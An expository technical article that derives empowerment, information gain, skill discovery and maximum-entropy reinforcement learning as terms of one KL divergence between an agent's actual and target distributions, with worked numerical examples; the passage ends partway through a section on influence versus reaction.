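# Deriving empowerment and information gain from a single divergence between actual and target distributions

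## What are empowerment, information gain and a divergence between distributions?

In robotics and reinforcement learning, an agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them. Its designer usually gives it an objective, a number that its behaviour should make as large or as small as possible, such as the score in a game. An intrinsic objective is one that the agent computes from its own sensing and acting, so it has something to pursue even without an assigned task. The idea comes from psychology, where intrinsic motivation means doing something for its own sake, such as out of curiosity, rather than for a separate reward.

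Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, note that researchers often turn to intrinsic objectives when the environment gives no reward signal and the agent's goal is unspecified. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, say that a good intrinsic objective should be independent of any task and that the agent should be able to compute it from its own sensor readings. They also say it should carry over to a different body without retuning, while still reflecting what that body can do.

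The three main intrinsic objectives here are empowerment, which concerns how much an agent can influence what it later senses; information gain, which concerns how much it stands to learn; and skill discovery, which concerns how many distinguishable behaviours it has. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) proposes that all three are terms of a single divergence between the distribution of what happens to the agent and a target distribution. Understanding this proposal requires a few definitions from information theory.

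### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

Let x be the agent's inputs, meaning everything it senses, and let z be any other random variable in the system, such as an action or an estimate of something hidden. Hafner and colleagues call z a "latent".

The entropy of x is the average surprise at its value:

H(x) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural. One nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair choice among four things has 2 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because its result is rarely surprising.

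The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions over the same variable. It is the average log ratio of the two, with the average taken under the first:

KL(p ‖ τ) = Σ p(x) log₂ ( p(x) / τ(x) )

Suppose the actual distribution p is a fair coin and the target τ gives heads a probability of 3/4. The divergence is ½ log₂(0.5/0.75) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.25), about 0.21 bits. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.19 bits, so the order matters. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are equal, and infinite if an outcome possible under p has zero probability under τ. An agent's behaviour helps determine p, so acting differently changes both the ratio inside the logarithm and the weights of the average.

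Most of the derivations in this subject rest on the chain rule. Any joint distribution factors as p(x, z) = p(x) p(z | x), the target factors in the same way, and the logarithm turns the products into sums. Hence

KL( p(x, z) ‖ τ(x, z) ) = KL( p(x) ‖ τ(x) ) + E KL( p(z | x) ‖ τ(z | x) )

where E is an average over the inputs the agent really receives. The first term is the mismatch in the inputs alone. The second is the mismatch in how z depends on them. The rule holds equally with x and z exchanged, which is why one divergence can yield several different-looking sums.

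Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning the other. It has three equivalent forms:

I(x; z) = H(z) − H(z | x) = H(x) − H(x | z) = KL( p(x, z) ‖ p(x) p(z) )

Suppose an agent sets a switch up or down with equal probability, and a lamp follows the switch nine times in ten. An observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the switch before looking at the lamp and 0.47 bits afterwards, so the lamp carries 0.53 bits of information about the switch. The third form gives the same number as a divergence from the actual joint distribution to one in which the lamp and switch are independent. An agent that minimised this divergence would remove the dependence between them. Minimising a divergence can therefore create or remove information, depending on the target.

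### The information bound

Computing mutual information exactly requires the true conditional distribution p(z | x), and in any environment of realistic size nobody has it. The usual way round the problem dates from 2003, when Barber and Agakov, in *The IM Algorithm*, replaced the true conditional with a learned one, q(z | x):

I(x; z) ≥ H(z) + E log₂ q(z | x)

The right-hand side is the information bound. It holds because the gap between the two sides is E KL( p(z | x) ‖ q(z | x) ), the average error of the learned conditional, and a KL divergence is never negative. The gap is zero when q is right, and any error in q lowers the bound without changing the true information. The switch and lamp example shows how large the gap can be.

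| Probability q gives to "switch matches lamp" | Bound (bits) | Gap to the true 0.53 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (correct) | 0.53 | 0 |
| 0.99 (overconfident) | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 (ignores the lamp) | 0 | 0.53 |
| 0.10 (backwards) | −2.01 | 2.54 |

A negative bound is useless because mutual information cannot be negative, but negative bounds do occur in practice. When Barber and Agakov compared decoders for a mobile-phone transmission problem, they omitted a few poor results with negative bounds from their plot. Their algorithm alternates between improving q and improving the process that generates the data. An agent that maximises the bound also does both, so its score can rise because it has more influence on its inputs or only because q has become better at decoding them. The agent may also overlook a behaviour with highly informative effects because q cannot yet decode them.

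### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, introduced the measure in 2005 as a universal substitute for hand-made utility functions. Sugar matters to a bacterium, rank to a chimpanzee and money to a person, and the common feature, they argued, is that more of each brings more options. Counting available actions would be too crude a measure of options, because several actions may have the same effect and one action may have different effects on different occasions. They therefore treated the agent's body and surroundings as a communication channel. The agent sends a sequence of n actions, aⁿ, into the world and reads its sensor n steps later. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

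empowerment = max over p(aⁿ) of I( aⁿ ; x at time t + n )

The maximum is taken over all distributions of action sequences, while the environment and the agent's body fix the channel. Only influence that the agent can perceive counts. If a patient can make a particular neuron fire but never senses any result, that control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon could see it.

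In one of their experiments, an agent on a grid had a sensor with 16 possible readings, which limits the capacity to log₂ 16 = 4 bits. An evolutionary search looked for the set of moves that maximised four-step empowerment. Near a signal source at the centre of the grid, the search reached the full 4 bits with just four moves. Twenty cells away, it reached 2.807 bits, equivalent to seven distinguishable readings, because the agent could not travel far enough in four steps to change its bearing to the source much.

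Capacity depends on what the agent could do, rather than what it does. Imagine a room with four doors, each of which always leads to a different-looking room. An agent that chose among the doors with equal probability would transmit log₂ 4 = 2 bits to its next input. No other policy transmits more, so the agent's empowerment in that room is 2 bits. If the agent always takes the first door, its action has zero entropy, so the mutual information between its action and its next input is 0. If it tosses a coin to choose between two of the doors, the mutual information is 1 bit. The capacity is still 2 bits under both of these policies.

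Hafner and colleagues call the two quantities potential and realised empowerment. Realised empowerment cannot exceed potential empowerment, because potential empowerment is the maximum over candidate behaviours and the agent's present behaviour is one of them. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove a similar inequality for agents that respond to what they see. They stress that the maximising distribution is used to score a state, not to predict behaviour.

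The two objectives reward different behaviour. An agent that maximises potential empowerment goes to the room with four doors, but it may take a completely predictable route or stand still once it arrives. An agent that maximises realised empowerment has to keep its actions varied, because I(a; x) cannot exceed H(a). Hafner and colleagues cite Salge and colleagues for the realised reading, but that 2014 paper defines the potential one, in which the agent calculates how it could affect the world without having to act.

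Empowerment also has open-loop and closed-loop versions. The 2005 definition is open-loop, meaning the agent commits to the whole action sequence in advance. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) credits Capdepuy (2011) with the closed-loop version, in which each action can depend on what the agent has sensed so far. This version replaces mutual information with directed information, the sum over time steps of how much information the actions so far give about the next observation, given the earlier observations.

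### Information gain

The oldest of the three measures comes from statistics. In 1956 Lindley asked how much information an experiment provides, and answered with Shannon's entropy. The experimenter starts with a prior distribution over an unknown quantity z, sees data x, and ends with a posterior distribution. The expected information gain is the average drop in entropy from prior to posterior:

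information gain = H(z) − H(z | x) = I(x; z)

Lindley intended it for experiments whose purpose is knowledge about the world and not a decision.

Suppose a coin is in one of four closed boxes, with equal probability. Opening one box finds the coin a quarter of the time, for a gain of 2 bits, and otherwise leaves three candidates, for a gain of 0.42 bits. The expected gain is 0.81 bits. Asking whether the coin is in the left-hand pair of boxes yields exactly 1 bit whatever the answer, so it is the better experiment. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) points out that the expected gain is never negative, but an individual result can leave the experimenter less certain. For example, if someone is 90 per cent sure of a diagnosis and a test result lowers that to 50 per cent, their uncertainty rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit.

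For an agent, z is a hidden state of the world or a parameter of the rules by which the world changes, and choosing an experiment means choosing what to do next. An agent that opens a cupboard to see what is inside is running an experiment. Watching static on a screen provides unpredictable inputs but no information gain, if the static doesn't depend on anything the agent is trying to find out.

### Skill discovery

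*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) presents a method for an agent to discover for itself which outcomes it can reliably bring about. The method uses options, which are policies with their own stopping conditions. Later papers mostly call them skills. The agent draws a skill z and follows its policy until it stops in a final state. The objective is the mutual information between the skill and the final state, given the starting state.

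Counting skills can overstate how many options an agent has, as a small example of theirs shows. Skill 1 always leads to one state, and skills 2 and 3 both always lead to another. The agent therefore has two distinct options, and the information between skill and state is at most 1 bit. The agent reaches that maximum by choosing skill 1 half the time and dividing the other half between skills 2 and 3 in any proportion. Choosing all three equally often gives 0.92 bits.

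Gregor and colleagues used the information bound to make the objective trainable. A reverse predictor q predicts which skill the agent was following from the final state, and the agent's reward is log q(z | final state) − log p(z). The reward is high when the final state makes the skill easy to identify. In one test, an agent with 30 skills, drawn uniformly, moved on a grid where a random push followed each step with probability 0.2. The largest possible reward was log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits. After training, different skills led to different, localised places on the grid.

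Their second test compared open-loop empowerment, which assumes the agent commits to a sequence of actions in advance, with skills that respond to the current state. The agent moved in an open square laid out like a chessboard. Half the cells allowed only left and right moves, the other half allowed only up and down moves, and a wrong move sent the agent to a trap. Valid moves sometimes failed at random, so an agent following a fixed sequence soon lost track of which kind of cell it was on. Open-loop empowerment inside the square was very small, and it shrank as the sequences grew longer. When its skills could respond to the current state, the agent learned to reach locations all over the square. An agent's measured influence therefore depends heavily on whether the definition allows it to choose each action based on its current state.

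### Three objectives with one form

Designers have practical reasons to want a single source for objectives like these. If they add a curiosity bonus and an empowerment bonus to a task reward, they must choose the weights, and they have no principle for deciding which bonuses belong together or whether one is missing. Biehl and colleagues knew of no unified or comparative treatment of active inference (a theory of perception and action from neuroscience) and the other intrinsic motivations, which they attributed partly to the lack of a suitable mathematical framework. Hafner and colleagues propose choosing the latent variables and the target distribution, expanding the divergence, and identifying the resulting terms. Their paper is conceptual and reports no new experiments.

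Empowerment, information gain and skill discovery are all mutual informations between the agent's inputs and some other variable, though they came from statistics, artificial life and deep reinforcement learning over sixty years. They differ in what the agent controls. In Lindley's problem, z is already fixed, and the agent can only choose which inputs to seek. In empowerment, z is the agent's own action sequence, and the environment determines how actions affect inputs. In skill discovery, z is a label that has no meaning until training ties it to a behaviour. Gregor and colleagues presented their objective as a rival to curiosity, warning that an agent that tries to understand its observations may end up with less control over its environment. The shared form could point to a common origin, or it could arise only because mutual information is the standard measure of dependence between two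 variables, so anyone who quantifies a connection between an agent and its world is likely to use it.

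## How can perception and action minimise the same divergence?

Researchers had already written perception and action separately as the minimisation of a KL divergence before Hafner and colleagues joined the two. Variational inference treats perception as changing an agent's beliefs while its sensory inputs stay fixed, and KL control treats action as changing its future inputs.

### Variational inference

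A latent variable model explains inputs x through hidden causes z. It has a prior τ(z), which gives the probability of each cause before any input arrives, and an observation model τ(x | z), which gives the probability of each input under each cause. When a particular input x̄ arrives, Bayes' rule defines the exact posterior τ(z | x̄). For most models of interest nobody can compute it, because that would mean summing over every possible cause. Variational inference uses a simpler belief p(z | x̄) instead, and adjusts it to bring the divergence from the exact posterior as low as possible:

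KL( p(z | x̄) ‖ τ(z | x̄) ) − log τ(x̄) = KL( p(z | x̄) ‖ τ(z) ) − E log τ(x̄ | z)

The belief has no effect on log τ(x̄), so lowering the right-hand side brings the belief closer to the posterior. (Hafner and colleagues mistakenly print this constant with a plus sign, but this doesn't affect which belief is best.) The right-hand side is the variational free energy, and it contains only quantities the agent can compute. It equals complexity (how far the belief has moved from the prior) minus accuracy (how well the belief accounts for the input).

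Suppose the agent's model is the earlier switch and lamp, which agree nine times in ten, with "lit" matching "up". The agent sees that the lamp is lit and has to form a belief about the switch.

| Belief that the switch is up | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | Free energy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (ignores the lamp) | 0 | −1.74 | 1.74 |
| 0.9 (exact posterior) | 0.53 | −0.47 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 (certain) | 1.00 | −0.15 | 1.15 |

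The minimum free energy is 1 bit, which is the surprise of a lit lamp under this model (−log₂ 0.5). No belief can lower it further, because changing a belief doesn't change whether the lamp is lit.

### KL control

In ordinary control theory, an agent picks actions from a list and each one has a cost. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, let the agent choose the probabilities of its next state directly, and charged it for departing from the passive dynamics, which describe how the system would evolve without any control. The cost of one step is

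q(x) + KL( u(· | x) ‖ p₀(· | x) )

where q(x) measures how undesirable the state is, u holds the transition probabilities that the agent chooses and p₀ holds the passive ones. The agent may not give any probability to a transition that is impossible under p₀. That keeps the divergence finite, and it also stops the agent from jumping straight to its goal.

Todorov's simplest example is a coin that the agent can bias. Heads has a state cost of 1, tails has a state cost of 0, and the passive coin is fair. If the agent leaves the coin alone, the average total cost is 0.50 nats. If it forces tails every time, the state cost is zero, but the divergence from a fair coin is 0.69 nats. The total is lowest, at 0.38 nats, when heads comes up 27 per cent of the time. Optimal behaviour in this framework is usually random to some degree, because making an outcome certain increases the divergence from the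 passive distribution.

Another of his examples is a shortest-path problem on a graph. In one state, two routes are equally good, so the agent can follow the passive random walk with no control cost. In another, it has to steer towards one neighbour, at a control cost of 0.6. A state is therefore worth more if the agent can finish the task from it in several ways. This looks a little like keeping one's options open, although the cost contains no mutual information.

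Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, applied the divergence to whole trajectories. They defined

ψ(trajectory) = p₀(trajectory) × exp( −total state cost )

and showed that the expected cost of control is exactly KL( p ‖ ψ ), where p is the distribution of trajectories under the agent's control. The optimal p is ψ rescaled so that its probabilities sum to one. Finding good actions then becomes a problem of computing probabilities, and approximate inference methods can be used for it. In a block-stacking task, belief propagation, a standard method of this kind, found correct plans when there were four positions for the blocks and failed to converge when there were more. A slower method, the cluster variation method, found a correct plan in every run.

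Action and perception share more than a formula, because some control problems are equivalent to estimation problems. In *General duality between optimal control and estimation* (2008), Todorov imagined a sensor that reads 0 in state x with probability exp(−q(x)), where q(x) is the cost of being in that state. Let v(x) be the lowest expected cost from x onwards. Then exp(−v(x)) is proportional to the probability that the sensor will read 0 at every later step, so planning amounts to working out which states would explain a long run of zeros. Todorov found that control problems form a larger class than estimation problems, and only those with a suitably restricted cost have an estimation counterpart.

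Hafner and colleagues use a simpler target, τ(x) ∝ exp(r(x)), where r is a reward. Expanding the divergence gives

KL( p(x) ‖ τ(x) ) = −E r(x) − H(x) + constant

so the agent maximises reward plus the entropy of its inputs. They attribute this version to Kappen and colleagues, whose own target also includes the passive dynamics; the two agree when the passive dynamics are uniform over trajectories. A third option is to multiply exp(r(x)) by the agent's own controlled dynamics. The entropy then cancels and only expected reward is left, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but the target now shifts whenever the policy does. Whether an agent earns anything for varied inputs therefore depends on what its designer puts into the target.

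### Ortega and Braun's single objective

Before the 2020 paper, Ortega and Braun derived both learning and acting from one minimisation in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2010). They considered a designer who has a set of possible environments and an expert agent built for each, but doesn't know which environment a new agent will face. They chose the agent that minimises KL( expert ‖ agent ) over both actions and observations, averaged across the environments.

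The experts are the target here, so the divergence runs in the opposite direction to KL( actual ‖ target ). Ortega and Braun's direction, which takes the averages under the experts, penalises an agent for leaving out things that the experts do, whereas the reverse direction penalises it for doing things that the target almost rules out. Suppose two environments are equally likely, and the expert for one turns left 99 times in 100 while the expert for the other turns left half the time. In Ortega and Braun's direction, the agent's best opening policy is to turn left 74.5 per cent of the time, the average of the two. In the reverse direction, the best figure is about 91 per cent, because this direction heavily penalises right turns in the environment where the expert almost never makes one.

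Ortega and Braun also found that an agent can draw unwarranted conclusions about its environment if it treats its own actions as evidence. For example, an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in might turn left at random. If it treats that turn as ordinary data, it will become more confident that it is in the environment where experts turn left, though it has learned nothing. They therefore treated past actions as interventions, meaning values that the agent set itself and that carry no evidence about the environment. Under their Bayesian control rule, the agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts as that environment's expert would, and updates its beliefs only on the observations that follow. They proved that the agent's behaviour converges to that of the right expert, under conditions that limit how erratically evidence can accumulate.

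Pedro Ortega also co-wrote the 2020 paper, which keeps the treatment of past actions but reverses the divergence. Hafner and colleagues say they reversed it to support models whose exact posterior is intractable. With the reversed form, every average is also over what actually happens to the agent, so samples of its experience are enough to estimate the averages, provided that the probabilities inside them are known or can be approximated.

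### The joint divergence

The full objective covers inputs and latents together:

minimise over φ: KL( p_φ(x, z) ‖ τ(x, z) )

The actual distribution p_φ describes the process that generates the inputs, the beliefs and the actions. The parameters φ are whatever the agent can adjust directly, such as its policy or the settings of its beliefs. The agent cannot control other parts of p_φ, such as the physics of the environment, and may not know them. The target τ covers the same variables and need not sum to one.

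In this framework the model is τ, which can mislead readers used to statistics textbooks, where p is often the model. The agent's belief belongs to the actual distribution because the agent really has that belief. Hafner and colleagues took this reading from *TherML* (Alemi and Fischer, 2018), which studies representation learning by comparing two graphical models. World P is "what we have", and World Q is the target, the world Alemi and Fischer want. World Q specifies only which variables should depend on which, whereas Hafner and colleagues let the target specify a whole distribution.

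The target τ serves as a model because the best belief about z, for a given input, is the posterior under τ. It also expresses preferences, because the agent does better when its inputs are distributed as they are under τ. Hafner and colleagues treat the model's parameters as latents, so the agent can learn a model while the target stays fixed. The target specifies only the class of models and a prior over their parameters, and learning changes the agent's belief about those parameters. If the belief puts all its weight on one value, the result is the same as fitting the parameters in the usual way.

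By the chain rule, the joint divergence is the sum of the mismatch in the inputs, KL( p(x) ‖ τ(x) ), and the average error in the agent's beliefs given those inputs. For a fixed dataset, p(x) cannot change, so the agent can only improve its beliefs. The joint divergence then equals the average variational free energy minus H(x), which is constant, so minimising the free energy also minimises the divergence. If there are no latents, only KL( p(x) ‖ τ(x) ) remains, and minimising it is a control problem. An agent with both latents and influence over its inputs has to minimise the whole sum. Its actions also affect the belief error, because they determine which inputs it has to interpret.

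In the switch and lamp example, suppose the lamp is lit half the time and the agent's estimate of the switch agrees with the lamp nine times in ten. The target distribution gives a lit lamp more probability than an unlit one, and has a weaker correlation between the lamp and the switch.

| Estimate and lamp | Actual probability | Target probability |
|---|---|---|
| Up, lit | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Up, dark | 0.05 | 0.10 |
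| Down, lit | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Down, dark | 0.45 | 0.20 |

The joint divergence is 0.31 bits. The agent can cut this to 0.13 bits by adopting the target's posterior, which makes "up" 71 per cent likely when the lamp is lit and 33 per cent likely when it is dark. No further change of belief will reduce it. To remove the rest, the agent has to act on the lamp so that it is lit 70 per cent of the time.

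### Two ways to divide the divergence

Neither mutual information nor an information bound is visible in the chain rule above. They appear when the same logarithms are grouped differently. Writing the target as τ(z) τ(x | z), the log ratio inside the divergence is

log p(x) + log p(z | x) − log τ(z) − log τ(x | z)

Pairing log p(z | x) with log τ(z), and log p(x) with log τ(x | z), gives

KL( p(x, z) ‖ τ(x, z) ) = E KL( p(z | x) ‖ τ(z) ) − E[ log τ(x | z) − log p(x) ]

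The divergence on the right measures how far the agent's beliefs differ from the target's preferences over latents. The average of the expression in square brackets is Barber and Agakov's information bound, with the target's conditional distribution in place of the learned one. This average is high when inputs are varied overall but predictable from the latent.

Exchanging the roles of x and z gives the other division:

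KL( p(x, z) ‖ τ(x, z) ) = E KL( p(x | z) ‖ τ(x) ) − E[ log τ(z | x) − log p(z) ]

This time the preferences are over inputs, and the divergence that measures them resembles the cost in KL control, except that the inputs now depend on latents. The bound is high when the latent is uncertain beforehand and easy to identify from the inputs. Both equations are exact. The lamp example gives these values:

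| Preferences over | Preference cost (bits) | Information bound (bits) | Joint divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latent | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| The input | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The true mutual information is still 0.53 bits. Both bounds are lower because the target's conditional distributions differ from the actual ones.

The bound can only become large if the target captures some dependence between x and z. Hafner and colleagues call such a target expressive. Under a factorised target, in which x and z are independent, the divergence becomes

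I(x; z) + KL( p(x) ‖ τ(x) ) + KL( p(z) ‖ τ(z) )

and mutual information is a cost. In a poster on the framework, Hafner and colleagues put the contrast simply: agents with factorised targets minimise mutual information, and agents with expressive targets maximise it. The statement about factorised targets follows directly from the formula. The one about expressive targets needs more care, because the preference cost and the bound depend on the same actual distribution, and a change in behaviour that raises the bound may raise the cost as well.

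### Past and future inputs

An agent has to decide what to do partway through its life, when some inputs have arrived and others have not. Let x⁻ be the past inputs and x⁺ the future ones. The chain rule divides the joint divergence at the present moment:

KL( p(x⁻, z) ‖ τ(x⁻, z) ) + E KL( p(x⁺ | x⁻, z) ‖ τ(x⁺ | x⁻, z) )

The past part divides exactly as before, with preferences over latents. For the future part, Bayes' rule inside the target gives

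τ(x⁺ | x⁻, z) = τ(x⁺ | x⁻) × τ(z | x) / τ(z | x⁻)

and this separates a preference over future inputs from the quantity E[ log τ(z | x) − log τ(z | x⁻) ], which compares what the target implies about z after all the inputs with what it implies after the past ones alone. Everything up to this point is an equality.

The agent usually cannot compute the exact posterior τ(z | x⁻). Replacing it with the agent's own belief p(z | x⁻) introduces the inequality and gives a four-term upper bound on the joint divergence.

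| Term in the upper bound | Role |
|---|---|
| + E KL( p(z \| x⁻) ‖ τ(z) ) | Keeps beliefs close to the prior |
| − E[ log τ(x⁻ \| z) − log p(x⁻) ] | Representation learning: latents should account for past inputs |
| + E KL( p(x⁺ \| x⁻, z) ‖ τ(x⁺ \| x⁻) ) | Control: future inputs should match preferences |
| − E[ log τ(z \| x) − log p(z \| x⁻) ] | Exploration: future inputs should be informative about latents |

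Hafner and colleagues derive the same four terms differently. They start with the information bound expressed over latents, insert the intermediate belief p(z | x⁻), and then allow each half of the update to be approximate.

The upper bound exceeds the joint divergence by E KL( p(z | x⁻) ‖ τ(z | x⁻) ), the average error in the agent's present belief. The terms for the past already include this error, so the bound includes it twice. If the agent's inference is exact, the bound equals the joint divergence. Many practical agents train their representations on past data and, separately, their policies on predicted rewards. Hafner and colleagues point out that such agents minimise a bound of this kind rather than the joint divergence, and suggest that training everything together could do better.

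Ordinary statistical inference can leave out the terms for the future because it assumes that future inputs will follow the model, which makes their divergence from the target zero. Hafner and colleagues argue that this assumption makes no sense for an agent that can influence its inputs, because the agent would have no reason to act if the future already matched the target.

### Which latents produce which terms

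A robot driving down a corridor never directly observes which room it is heading for or how much its wheels slip, so it has to infer both. It can improve its estimates with the camera images it already has and with those it has yet to collect. A hidden state or a model parameter therefore contributes terms for both the past and the future.

By contrast, a wheel command is a random variable before the robot issues it, and it may have a large or small effect on what the camera will see. Afterwards its value is known, and the robot can no longer change how informative it was about images that have already arrived, so the term for the past is a constant. The same is true of skills. The agent conditions on past actions and skills as interventions, as Ortega and Braun recommended, and optimises only future ones.

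Hafner and colleagues list the resulting objectives as follows.

| Latent | Target | From past inputs | From future inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Factorised | None | Action entropy |
| Actions | Expressive | None | Empowerment |
| Skills | Expressive | None | Skill discovery |
| States | Expressive | Representation learning | Information gain |
| Parameters | Expressive | Model learning | Information gain |

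The table shows realised empowerment. The poster also treats the policy's parameters as a latent. Past inputs inform a belief about which policy is best, and future inputs can provide information gain about it. An agent with several kinds of latent combines the corresponding terms.

Hafner and colleagues also conclude from the table that designers should include an information gain term for every learned representation. Future inputs eventually become past inputs, so an agent's objective changes over time if it learns representations that explain past inputs but places no value on future inputs that would inform those representations. They give SLAC, a 2019 agent that combines representation learning with control, as an example.

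*MaxInfoRL* (2024), a later method that adds an exploration bonus to existing reinforcement learning algorithms, uses the framework in this spirit. It starts from a divergence between trajectories and derives reward, action entropy and information gain about unknown dynamics. The derivation depends on which distribution the averages are taken over. Suppose an agent thinks that a lamp is lit either nine times in ten or one time in ten, with equal probability, so that its overall prediction is one half. The information-gain term is the average of log p(next state | agent's prediction) − log p(next state | true dynamics). If the next states come from the true dynamics, the average is −0.53 bits, and minimising it rewards information gain. But the divergence as written in *MaxInfoRL* draws the next states from the agent's own predictions. The average is then +0.74 bits, and because it is itself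 a KL divergence, it can never be negative. Minimising it would steer the agent away from transitions it cannot yet predict.

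## How do empowerment and skill discovery come out of the joint divergence?

An agent's actions are random variables when it samples them from a policy, so they can serve as the latents in the joint divergence. Hafner and colleagues pair them with two targets. The first leads to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a common training method that favours unpredictable actions as well as high reward. The second leads to a version of empowerment, and replacing the actions with a skill then gives skill discovery.

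### Action entropy

Let x be a sequence of inputs and a the sequence of actions. At each step the agent senses something and then acts. The actual distribution is a product of two parts:

p(x, a) = env(x | a) × π(a | x)

Here env(x | a) is the product of the environment's probabilities for each input, given the earlier inputs and actions. Similarly, π(a | x) is the product of the policy's probabilities for each action, given the inputs so far and the earlier actions. The agent can change only π.

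The target for maximum-entropy reinforcement learning keeps the environment as it is, adds a reward factor, and replaces the policy with a fixed prior over actions:

τ(x, a) ∝ exp(r(x)) × env(x | a) × τ(a)

The environment part appears in both distributions, so it cancels in the log ratio:

KL( p ‖ τ ) = E log[ π(a | x) / τ(a) ] − E r(x) + constant

The first term is the divergence of the policy from the prior, summed over time steps. If the prior is uniform over N actions, each step contributes log N minus the entropy of the policy, so the agent maximises expected reward plus action entropy. For example, if pressing one button gives a reward of 1 and pressing the other gives nothing, the best policy presses the first button 73 per cent of the time (with entropy in nats). Todorov's biased coin gave the same split, because his passive coin corresponds to the uniform prior here.

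Hafner and colleagues say that this objective contains no mutual information because its target is factorised. This is loose, because inputs still depend on actions in the target through env(x | a). The actual distribution contains exactly the same dependence, so the agent's influence on its inputs cancels out, and strengthening or weakening it doesn't change the divergence.

The action term does contain information running the other way, from inputs to actions. With a uniform prior, the cost of one step is

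log N − H(a_t | inputs so far, earlier actions) = [ log N − H(a_t | earlier actions) ] + I( a_t ; inputs so far | earlier actions )

The last term is the information that the agent's inputs provide about its next action. It penalizes the agent for reacting to what it senses, so reacting is worthwhile only if it brings enough reward. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* defines an agent's plasticity using the same kind of information, as the most that its observations could influence its actions in any of a given set of environments.

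Action entropy can also reward choices that have no effect. For example, suppose a panel has four buttons, one that lights a lamp for a moment and three that do nothing. Without a task reward, a maximum-entropy agent presses each button a quarter of the time. Its actions have 2 bits of entropy, but the lamp gives only 0.81 bits of information about them.

Keeping the environment's dynamics in the target also makes the target's distribution over inputs depend on those dynamics as well as the reward, so the designer cannot freely specify which inputs the agent should prefer. Hafner and colleagues suggest removing the dynamics from the target. The entropy of the inputs then returns to the objective, and the agent explores by seeking varied inputs as well as by varying its actions.

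### A target that guesses the actions

To get empowerment, Hafner and colleagues use a target that contains a reverse predictor, a learned model that guesses each action from the inputs before and after it:

τ(x, a) = τ(x) × τ(a | x)

The first factor expresses preferences over inputs. They make it uniform in their main example, though it can include a reward. The second factor is the reverse predictor. Writing the actual distribution as p(a) p(x | a) and pairing the factors gives

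KL( p ‖ τ ) = E KL( p(x | a) ‖ τ(x) ) − E[ log τ(a | x) − log p(a) ]

This is the division with preferences over inputs, with actions as the latent. The first term is the control term, which is small when the inputs that follow each action sequence match the preferences. Hafner and colleagues call the second quantity generalised empowerment. It is Barber and Agakov's information bound, applied to all future actions and all future inputs. It can also be written as a sum over time steps:

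Σ E[ log τ(a_t | x, earlier actions) − log p(a_t | earlier actions) ]

(The paper has an inequality sign between the two versions, but for this target the chain rule makes them equal.)

The agent can be compared to a sender on a noisy communication line. The source is the distribution the actions are drawn from, the environment is the channel, and the reverse predictor is the decoder. The agent scores well when its actions are varied and the decoder can still recover them.

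On the four-button panel, suppose the agent presses each button a quarter of the time. A lit lamp identifies the button with certainty, so the score is log₂ 1 − log₂ ¼, or 2 bits. A dark lamp leaves three candidates, so the score is log₂ ⅓ − log₂ ¼, or about 0.42 bits. The agent can raise its average score by pressing the lamp button more often. When it presses that button half the time and splits the other presses equally among the other three, either result scores 1 bit, and no further change raises the average. This lowers its action entropy from 2 bits to 1.79 but raises its influence from 0.81 bits to 1.

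Gregor and colleagues tested a related method on a very noisy channel. The agent saw pictures of two handwritten digits and could raise or lower either digit, but the environment chose the handwritten examples at random. There were 100 pairs of digits and 3.6 billion possible pairs of pictures. The agent's measured influence reached 4.6 nats, equivalent to about 99.5 distinguishable outcomes, so random differences in handwriting added nothing to its score.

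### One later input or the whole sequence

The original definition of empowerment compares a sequence of actions with a single sensor reading at the end. Hafner and colleagues recover a version of this by restricting the reverse predictor. It still has the history up to time t, but the only future input it receives is the one k steps later. The information term then becomes

I( a_t, …, a_{t+k−1} ; x_{t+k} | history )

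(Their formula also includes the action at time t + k. But in their model the agent chooses that action after it has sensed x_{t+k}, so it cannot affect that input.)

The choice of horizon changes which behaviours score well. Suppose a lamp always shows the agent's latest switch setting, and the agent makes ten random settings in a row. The lamp's final state carries 1 bit about the settings, while the whole sequence carries 10 bits. A robot that waves an arm in front of its own camera may strongly influence the sequence of images but have no influence over the last one. If it moves a chair, it affects both. Hafner and colleagues recommend the sequence version and say that it can be seen as combining empowerment terms with different horizons. However, it also counts effects that vanish immediately, which the original measure counts only if they appear in the final reading.

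### Influence and reaction

Mutual information has no direction, so it can overstate an agent's influence when its actions depend on its inputs. Suppose a lamp flickers at random, and an agent sets a disconnected switch up whenever the lamp is lit and down whenever it is dark. Of the agent's next ten actions, the first copies a lamp state it has already seen, and the other nine copy states it has yet to see. The mutual information between its future actions and future inputs is therefore 9 bits, even though it has no influence over the lamp.

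*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* uses a conservation law from Massey and Massey: the mutual information between the action and input sequences equals the directed information from actions to inputs plus the directed information from inputs to actions. For the copying agent, all 9 bits are directed information from inputs to actions.

The joint divergence can also be divided so that only influence appears in the information term. This requires using the policy π(a | x) in place of the overall action distribution p(a):

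KL( p ‖ τ ) = E log[ env(x | a) / τ(x) ] − E[ log τ(a | x) − log π(a | x) ]

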